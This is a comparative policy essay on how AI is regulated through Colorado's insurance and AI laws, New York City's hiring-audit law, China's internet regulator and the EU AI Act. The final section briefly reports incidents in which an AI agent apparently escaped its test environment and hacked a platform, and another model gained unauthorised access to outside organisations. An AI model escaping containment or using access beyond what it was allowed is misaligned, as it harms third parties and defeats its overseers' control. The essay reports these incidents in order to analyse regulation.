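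## Insurance and hiring in Colorado and New York City

An insurer that rejects an applicant and an employer that discards a CV may both be relying on a score from a statistical model. Insurers in the United States need a state licence, and state insurance departments can examine insurers' records and punish violations. Employers need no licence to hire. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and similar agencies can pursue an employer that discriminates, but they don't routinely inspect employers. If sectors with existing supervisors get binding AI rules first, insurers should have faced such rules well before employers did. That is roughly what happened in Colorado, but New York City began enforcing a law on hiring algorithms before Colorado's first insurance rule took effect.

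### Colorado's insurance law

In July 2021 Colorado enacted SB21-169, which, according to JD Supra, prohibits licensed insurers from using outside data about consumers, or models that draw on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate. BCLP's *The Future of Insurance* (2023) lists credit scores, social media habits, purchases, education and court records as examples of the data.

Under the statute, a model is unlawful only if it correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, it leads to worse outcomes for the protected group, and the gap is bigger than the insurance risk reasonably explains. Suppose a life insurer's model rejects 10 percent of applicants from one racial group and 18 percent from another. If differences in expected claims explain 3 points of that 8-point gap, the other 5 could make the model unlawful.

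The legislature left the details to the insurance commissioner, who runs the Colorado Division of Insurance and could write rules for one type of insurance at a time. The commissioner started with individual life insurance in Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect on 14 November 2023, according to Willkie's *Colorado Adopts Life Insurer AI Governance and Risk Management Regulation* (2023). On 20 August 2025 the commissioner extended the regulation to private car insurance and health benefit plans, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports. Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the filing dates for the added types of insurance.

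| Type of insurance | Rule in effect | Progress report due | First compliance report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual life | November 2023 | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Private car and health benefit plans | October 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |

Insurers must file a compliance report every year after the first. They need written principles for using outside data and models, board oversight, an inventory of what they use and a process for choosing vendors. They must also document their tests for unfair discrimination, the results and what they did in response. According to Actuarial Review, the amended version names telematics, the data that some car insurers collect on how people drive. Much of this would be familiar to a bank's model risk department, but Colorado made it binding by putting it in a regulation.

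BCLP quotes Jason Lapham, the Division's director of big data and AI policy, as saying that some insurers had "fairly little to no governance" over these tools.

Regulation 10-1-1 lets insurers choose their own test. This is a weakness, because insurers generally don't ask applicants about race and so cannot directly compare racial groups. In September 2023 the Division circulated a separate draft under which life insurers would estimate race from names and addresses, then look further into any model whose approval rates differed between racial groups by 5 percentage points or more. It is unclear whether the Division has issued a final version.

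It is also unclear whether the Division has punished anyone. *What is the Colorado AI Insurance Law?*, a guide from the AI compliance software company FairNow, lists suspension and revocation of an insurer's licence among the possible penalties. The filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are. But the Division can tell who has filed, because it has a list of licensed insurers. Even a life insurer that uses no outside data must submit a signed statement that it uses none, so any life insurer that sends nothing has broken the rule.

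Having an existing supervisor saved Colorado less time and work than the cost argument suggests. The legislature still had to pass a statute, and the first rule took effect more than two years later. Car and health insurers did not have to show full compliance until five years after the statute passed. But the state did not have to build an agency, and its legislators did not have to settle every detail.

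### The general AI law that never took effect

Three years after the insurance law, Colorado's legislators tried to regulate AI across most of the economy at once. SB24-205, the Colorado AI Act, became law in May 2024, and its supporters called it the country's first "comprehensive AI law", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, medical care or a place in education. Companies that developed or used these "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them would also have had to assess their impact every year.

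Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. That office can sue a company, but it does not license the employers and landlords the Act covered, and it had no list of which ones used AI.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act "with reservations". Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that he warned of a complex compliance regime and of a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation. Legislators tried and failed to amend the Act in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the original Act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

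On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions, and it still covers a wide range of fields. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services among them. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still disclose their use of the technology and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general remains the only enforcer, with penalties of up to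 $20,000 per violation.

The main complaint about the 2024 Act was that it would hurt business. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* quotes Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state Senate, who argued that it would have "a chilling effect on attracting tech businesses" and had already driven some away. Goodwin also links the Act's rewrite to the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European Union's move to delay its own AI Act.

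Consumer and public-interest groups wanted to keep the stronger duties. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, had become less supportive of it. He called it "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

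### Breadth or the missing supervisor?

Opponents objected to the Act's duties and to how much of the economy it covered. SB26-189 cuts the duties and leaves enforcement with the attorney general. It doesn't create a supervisor or give each field to an agency that already knew it, as legislators could have done if the lack of a supervisor had been the main problem. Heavy duties spread over many industries therefore explain the repeal more directly than the missing supervisor does.

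But a supervisor might have made a broad law easier to keep in force. Insurers that disliked a detail of the insurance rules could argue with the commissioner, who was free to begin with life insurance and leave other lines for later. The main duties in SB24-205 were part of the statute, covered every field, and had one start date. The attorney general could write detailed rules but could not drop the duties. Companies that wanted a substantial change had to go to the legislature, and they could try again every session. In August 2025 the commissioner extended the insurance rule and legislators postponed SB24-205.

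The 2024 Act also made compliance easier for firms that already had a supervisor. It treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to SB21-169 and the commissioner's rules, and a similar provision covered banks whose examiners applied equivalent standards. These firms had less reason to oppose the Act than employers, landlords and software companies, which had no such provision.

Politics may matter more than the factors above. SB21-169 affected one industry and passed more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A 1945 federal statute leaves most insurance regulation to the states, so insurers were used to state rules and the federal government had less reason to object to another. The general Act had not yet taken effect when the White House was campaigning against state AI laws. The Act's breadth and bad timing probably hurt it most, although a supervisor could have let Colorado delay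 or soften the rules one field at a time.

### New York City's audit law

Breadth cannot explain what happened to New York City's Local Law 144, which covers a single activity. The law dates from December 2021, five months after Colorado's insurance statute. It applies to software that scores or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what an employer must do to use such a tool:

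- have an independent auditor check it for bias every year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool.

The department also enforces the law, and began doing so on 5 July 2023 after two delays. It licenses some trades, but ordinary employers don't need its permission to hire.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool advances 90 of 300 men (30 percent) and 63 of 300 women (21 percent), the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

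Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied and can keep using the tool under this law, but the published figure is useful to anyone considering suing it for discrimination.

### 391 employers, 18 audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers and employers whose audits they had already found. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on job sites, as a keen applicant might.

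The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit and 12 (4 percent) a notice. The sample leaned towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for any of the jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

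Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, used no tool that the law covered, or posted the report where nobody could find it. It could even mean that the law worked. One employer said it had decided not to use these tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere.

Later evidence looks similar. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a public tracker showing that 25 companies had posted reports by September 2024 and that two had since taken theirs down. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report put the share using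 applicant-tracking software above 98 percent. Much of that software may fall outside the law.

Some employers seem to have quickly stopped fulfilling the yearly duty. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues identified, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Even a published audit can be hard to interpret, because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 90 of 300 men and 78 of 300 women, which gives women a comfortable ratio of 0.87. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 78 out of 400, and their ratio would fall to 0.65. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.48.

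Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The share drops to 28 percent if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others. That assumption is more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty for a document meant to reassure job seekers.

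Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, and auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Bad figures still become public, though. In the larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

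When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains if employers worry about enforcement.) The publications listed only companies that had already published something, and these were presumably among the more law-abiding employers.

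In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the city covered the cost of the statute but not most of the cost of the agency.

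Sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gave it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller found that the department could look for violations without waiting for a complaint but rarely did.

Either way, employers faced little financial risk. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a full year could cost up to $547,500. Suppose 1,000 employers failed to post a required audit. At a rate of two complaints in two years, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a complaint in a given year. Even if every complaint led to the maximum fine, the expected cost would be about $550 a year, probably less than the price of the audit.

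### Early law, little visible compliance

Local Law 144 is strong evidence against the strict version of the hypothesis, because New York City started enforcing it four months before Colorado's first insurance regulation took effect. The comparison within New York is even stronger evidence. The state's insurance supervisor wrote to life insurers about outside data and models in 2019, and to insurers about AI in 2024, but both letters were guidance. Between those letters, the city council passed a binding rule for employers, although it had no supervisor to work through. Insurers come first only under the wider version of the hypothesis, which counts enforceable guidance.

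A legislature can therefore pass binding rules early for an activity that has no supervisor. After New York City did so, visible compliance was low and enforcement was rare, although nobody knows how many employers broke the law. Colorado's filings are confidential, so the two places can't be properly compared. The Colorado Division of Insurance should know which insurers have reported, but the public doesn't know whether those insurers' models treat people any more fairly.

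The lack of an existing supervisor is also only one possible reason for New York's results. Colorado's commissioner oversees hundreds of insurers, while New York City has well over 100,000 employers, a number that even a licensing office would struggle to supervise.

Some of the trouble came from the law's drafting, which lets employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Neither change requires a licence. Large American employers have filed workforce statistics with the EEOC for decades without needing its permission to hire.

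Relying on complaints was a poor choice for hiring in particular, because a rejected applicant usually gets a form letter or hears nothing, and cannot see whether software made the decision. The department might therefore receive no complaints even if every employer were breaking the law.

A licence doesn't guarantee compliance either, because a register of licence holders helps only if officials use it. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, which need a licence from the department, and Wright and colleagues found no audits from any of them. This is weak evidence, because they built their sample around employers.

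After the comptroller's review, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Employers still don't need a licence. If many more of them start posting audits, it will be because of inspectors and money, and licensing power will look less important than the hypothesis implies.

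## China's internet regulator and generative AI

Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public have faced binding rules since January 2023, more than two years before the European Union's AI law placed duties on model developers. A rule specific to generative AI followed in August 2023. The rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which already policed what people read and post online. Most of the supervisors discussed so far regulate the firms that use AI. The CAC also regulates the companies that build general-purpose models, but it treats them much like publishers.

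### Powers the regulator already had

The CAC became prominent in 2013 through a crackdown on social media, according to *Translation* (Creemers, 2018), an English version of one of the agency's rules with a short commentary. It worked within an older system of internet law. Rules from China's cabinet, translated by China Daily as *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, require commercial websites to get a licence from the telecommunications authorities and non-commercial ones to file their details. The CAC licenses online news services. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also requires network operators to "accept supervision from government", in the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

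The rule that Creemers translated took effect in November 2018 and matters most for AI. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capacity", which means that people can use them to air opinions or to get others to act together. Forums, chat rooms and short-video apps all count. Before launching such a service, a company must assess its security and report to the local CAC office and the police. The assessment covers:

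- the staff who check content;
- how the company verifies users' real identities;
- what records it keeps of their activity;
- how it stops unlawful information from spreading;
- how it would help the police and security services.

Officials review the report. They can order the company to repeat the assessment and can inspect its premises. A company also needs a new assessment if it adopts a technology that greatly changes its influence on public opinion.

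By the end of 2018, the CAC could inspect and punish internet companies, and it had a procedure for examining new technology. But it had no register of companies that used algorithms until it created one through its first AI rule, so it only partly fits the definition of an existing supervisor. California's DMV was in a similar position with driverless cars, except that the state legislature had to pass a statute first.

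### Five rules in under five years

| Subject | Issued | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | File the algorithm; let users turn off personal recommendations |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; verify users' identities |
| Generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | Assess and file the service; control its content |
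| Labelling | March 2025 | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden mark |
| Human-like AI companions | April 2026 | July 2026 | Limit emotional dependence; protect minors |

The first rule covers software that picks the next video, ranks search results or assigns orders to delivery workers. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives one of its duties as upholding "mainstream value orientations". Companies must also avoid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. A service that can shape public opinion must file details of its algorithm within 10 working days of starting. If the materials are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number. The maximum fine for failing to file is only 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

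The CAC adopted the synthetic media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the rule concerns swapped faces and cloned voices, but AGORA's text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also covers "question-and-answer dialogues". China had therefore adopted a binding rule that applied to chatbots before most people had used one.

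The generative AI rule took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model that produced banned material. The final version, reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is milder. It calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, drops the retraining deadline and exempts AI not offered to the public. Providers must still uphold the "Core Socialist Values", use lawful training data and explain that data to inspectors on request.

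The 2025 labelling rule requires AI-generated material to carry a visible label and a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the mark and warn users when material appears to be AI-generated.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions on 10 April 2026. These services imitate a person's character and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026), a guide in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, explains that companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, or encourage any user to become dependent. A service with 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send a security assessment to the provincial CAC office.

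### How a chatbot gets a filing number

The CAC has turned filing for chatbots into something close to prior approval, though on paper it looks like a formality that a company completes after launch. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public once it had clearance, on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI rule took effect. Mahoney and Thelen would call this use of the filing procedure conversion.

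The detailed tests come from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard with broadly similar tests replaced it in November 2025. Neither is binding by itself, but a company that ignores the tests can hardly expect a filing number. Under the 2024 document, a company with its own model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
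2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The model must turn down at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.
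4. It sends the results to the provincial CAC office, which reviews them and can test the model itself.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the names and numbers of successful services.

The official tests can be hard to predict. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models, including questions about President Xi Jinping. An employee at one company said the company failed the first time without a clear reason and the whole process took months.

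An app that simply calls a model with a filing number goes through a lighter process, called registration, at the local CAC office. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or features, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Both must display the name and number of the model they use. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so companies filed more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

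These figures show that the process can handle many applications, but not how strict it is, because the CAC does not publish the applications it rejects. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a human-like companion.

### What happens without a number

If a company offers a chatbot without filing it, officials can warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC can also ask other authorities to block a foreign service that breaks the rules. The synthetic media rule requires app stores to check filings, so an unfiled app may never reach many potential users.

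In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unfiled models, missing labels, weak content filters and the deliberate contamination of training data. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official summary carried by Xinhua. They had also dealt with 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store.

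The summary does not state how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing, how many were large, or how many came back under another name. Even so, this enforcement is far more visible than New York City's enforcement of its hiring law. The CAC doesn't have to wait for complaints, and it can enlist app stores that depend on its goodwill.

Large foreign companies have to file too. Apple's AI features were among seven services for phones that completed filing in July 2026, about 21 months after Apple launched them in the United States. In November Apple extended the filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Filing was probably not the only cause of the delay, since Apple also needed a Chinese partner to supply a model.

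### The general law that has not followed

China still had no national AI law in November 2026, according to the business news site Caixin (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). An official at the state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. The cabinet had put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023.

This is some of the best evidence for the cost argument. Faced with the same technology, the same government had a binding rule for generative AI in force through its internet regulator in less than nine months, but was still preparing the general law more than three years later. In April 2026, Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) judged in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that China's system of AI regulation had basically taken shape, although it consisted largely of departmental rules under older statutes.

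The comparison is imperfect because a general law would cover far more than chatbots and might restrict industries that the government wants to grow. The existing rules also make such a law less urgent, so the delay may reflect a lack of need as well as the difficulty of passing a statute.

China also seems to support the hypothesis more here than in the medical device comparison, because the internet regulator behind the binding rules on algorithms was a supervisor too, or very nearly one.

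### What a content regulator looks for

Rules usually inherit the limits of the regulatory system they belong to, and the Chinese rules focus mainly on the content a model produces for the public. Legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the generative AI rule as aimed at public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content. Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, warn that regulating AI may take the CAC beyond its core competence, the control of online content. They also found that, as of June 2024, no Chinese AI law based its duties on computing power used.

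The test in step 2 tolerates 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. A model that handled political questions perfectly but gave competent instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen once in every 1,000 answers could therefore pass easily. A 90 percent threshold makes some sense for offensive or inaccurate text, where harm builds up with the number of bad answers, but little sense when one answer could cause a disaster.

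The 2024 technical document asked companies to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in 2025, discusses similar dangers but is advisory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so Chinese industry is evidently aware of these dangers.

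The generative AI rule exempts companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could use its most capable model internally to write code or run experiments for months before filing anything. Data and cybersecurity laws would still apply. Ethics rules issued in March 2026 may reach further, because they cover AI activities that pose ethical risks. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations must set up ethics committees, and certain high-risk work affecting human behaviour, emotions or health needs expert review. The lab's own committee reviews most other work.

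The rules are harder to apply to openly released models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, the numbers needed to run a copy. If DeepSeek offers a chatbot in China, it has to file the chatbot, and another company that builds a public service on the same weights has to file or register that service. It is unclear whether publishing weights alone counts as providing a service. The download does not include the filters around DeepSeek's chatbot, and a user abroad can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The CAC has removed nine datasets, which shows that it will act against some open releases, but removing a file from a Chinese website does little about copies elsewhere.

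### Politics as the alternative explanation

China's leaders may have moved quickly simply because they feared what chatbots would tell people. Creemers notes that the government sees online services that could destabilise public opinion as a cybersecurity risk. China Media Project, a research group, read the 2018 assessment rule as an attempt to "prepare for and neutralize" shocks from new technologies. On this view, the government would have found a way to control chatbots even if it had to set up a new agency.

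China's form of government also helped, because departments can issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature and companies have little chance of overturning them in court. Companies can still influence a draft, as the softer final version of the generative AI rule suggests, but they cannot go back to an elected legislature every session to seek changes, as opponents of Colorado's AI Act did.

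Politics explains the aims of the rules better than the cost argument does. A regulator worried mainly about biological weapons would have written different test questions. But fear of unrest does not easily explain why the CAC also added duties covering delivery workers' pay, unfair prices and lonely users' attachment to AI companions. Those additions look more like layering, because a regulator with a filing system can attach another duty to it at little extra cost.

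The speed is harder to explain. The political priority gave officials a reason to hurry, and existing procedures left them less to build. The Chinese case alone cannot show how much each contributed, because the same concern about public opinion had produced the regulator and its assessment procedure.

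## The European Union's general AI law and its turn back to sector rules

The European Union's AI Act, a general AI law, is the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis on timing. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Companies that make general-purpose AI models had no supervisor of their own, but they have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Makers of AI medical devices, who have dealt with certifiers and national authorities for decades, have until August 2028 to meet its requirements.

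*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* set the later dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Council of the EU had earlier described a timetable ending in August 2027.

| What starts | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
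| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

This is nearly the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Employers need no licence to hire, yet the requirements for hiring software start eight months before those for medical devices. A bank and an unlicensed online lender that use the same software to score borrowers face the same date, which was one of the results that would count against the hypothesis.

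However, the table includes only rules written for AI. European medical device law already applied to diagnostic software, and certifiers were approving AI products under it well before the AI Act. As in aviation, older binding rules covered supervised products before dedicated AI rules did.

### Why model makers came first

The duties on model makers needed less preparation. Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Under the Act, a model counts as one of these by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duties apply to only a few dozen companies, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply.

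The high-risk requirements depend on technical standards and national authorities, and both were late. The European Union cites these delays as its reasons for postponing the requirements. The missing authorities fit the cost argument, since governments had been slow to build the bodies they needed. But medical devices and banks already had authorities, and the EU postponed the requirements for them too.

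It also helped that a statute was already on its way. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added most of them after ChatGPT had made such models a political issue. They had already done most of the work of passing a statute for other reasons, so adding a chapter on models took little extra effort. A country that had to start a separate bill for frontier labs would have to do that work from the beginning.

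The duties are also lighter than their early date suggests. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, nobody could punish a company for ignoring the rules. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers as slow to disclose what they had trained on.

### What the AI Office can do

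The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024. The Commission already enforced competition law and the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, so the Office did not have to start from nothing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over model makers that are meant to escalate:

1. It can demand documents and information.
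2. If those are not enough, or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can require a company to fix a problem or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can back these up with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

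A company that realizes it is building a model in the most advanced group must tell the Commission, which gives the Office something like a register. The Office can therefore identify, examine and punish these companies, so it comes close to the definition of a supervisor. It has no licensing power, since companies can release models without its permission. The Act created the supervisor and its rules together, whereas under the hypothesis the supervisor should come first.

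Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. The Office had more than 140 staff in the first half of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts.

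The July 2026 amendments gave this small team more to do. The Office alone now enforces the Act for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a lab's chatbot, and for AI built into very large online platforms. For these systems, it can enter a company's European premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. It must also check these systems before they go on sale if they are high-risk and the Act requires an outside assessment. This is a narrow form of prior approval that does not cover the underlying models.

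### Questions but no known fines

Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Office relied on talks with companies about how they were complying. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and says they would continue, with formal powers in reserve. Such talks correspond to the base of Braithwaite's pyramid.

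The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler's firm represents model makers in their dealings with the EU.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which retells a Euractiv report, the Office asked the 30-odd companies about copyright and selected developers of advanced models about security. The security questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

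Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the July amendments' provisions on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It is unclear whether the Office meant the phrase in the same way when it wrote to model makers.

The Commission asked harder questions after two incidents in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission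 was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

The Office may not have the power to punish the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats whether the Act covers models that escape during testing as an open question. The code of practice gives the Commission a partial answer, because both companies have signed it and signatories promise to manage risks during development as well as after release, but the code is voluntary. If the lawyers are right, the EU has much the same gap as China, where a lab can use its most capable model internally without filing it.

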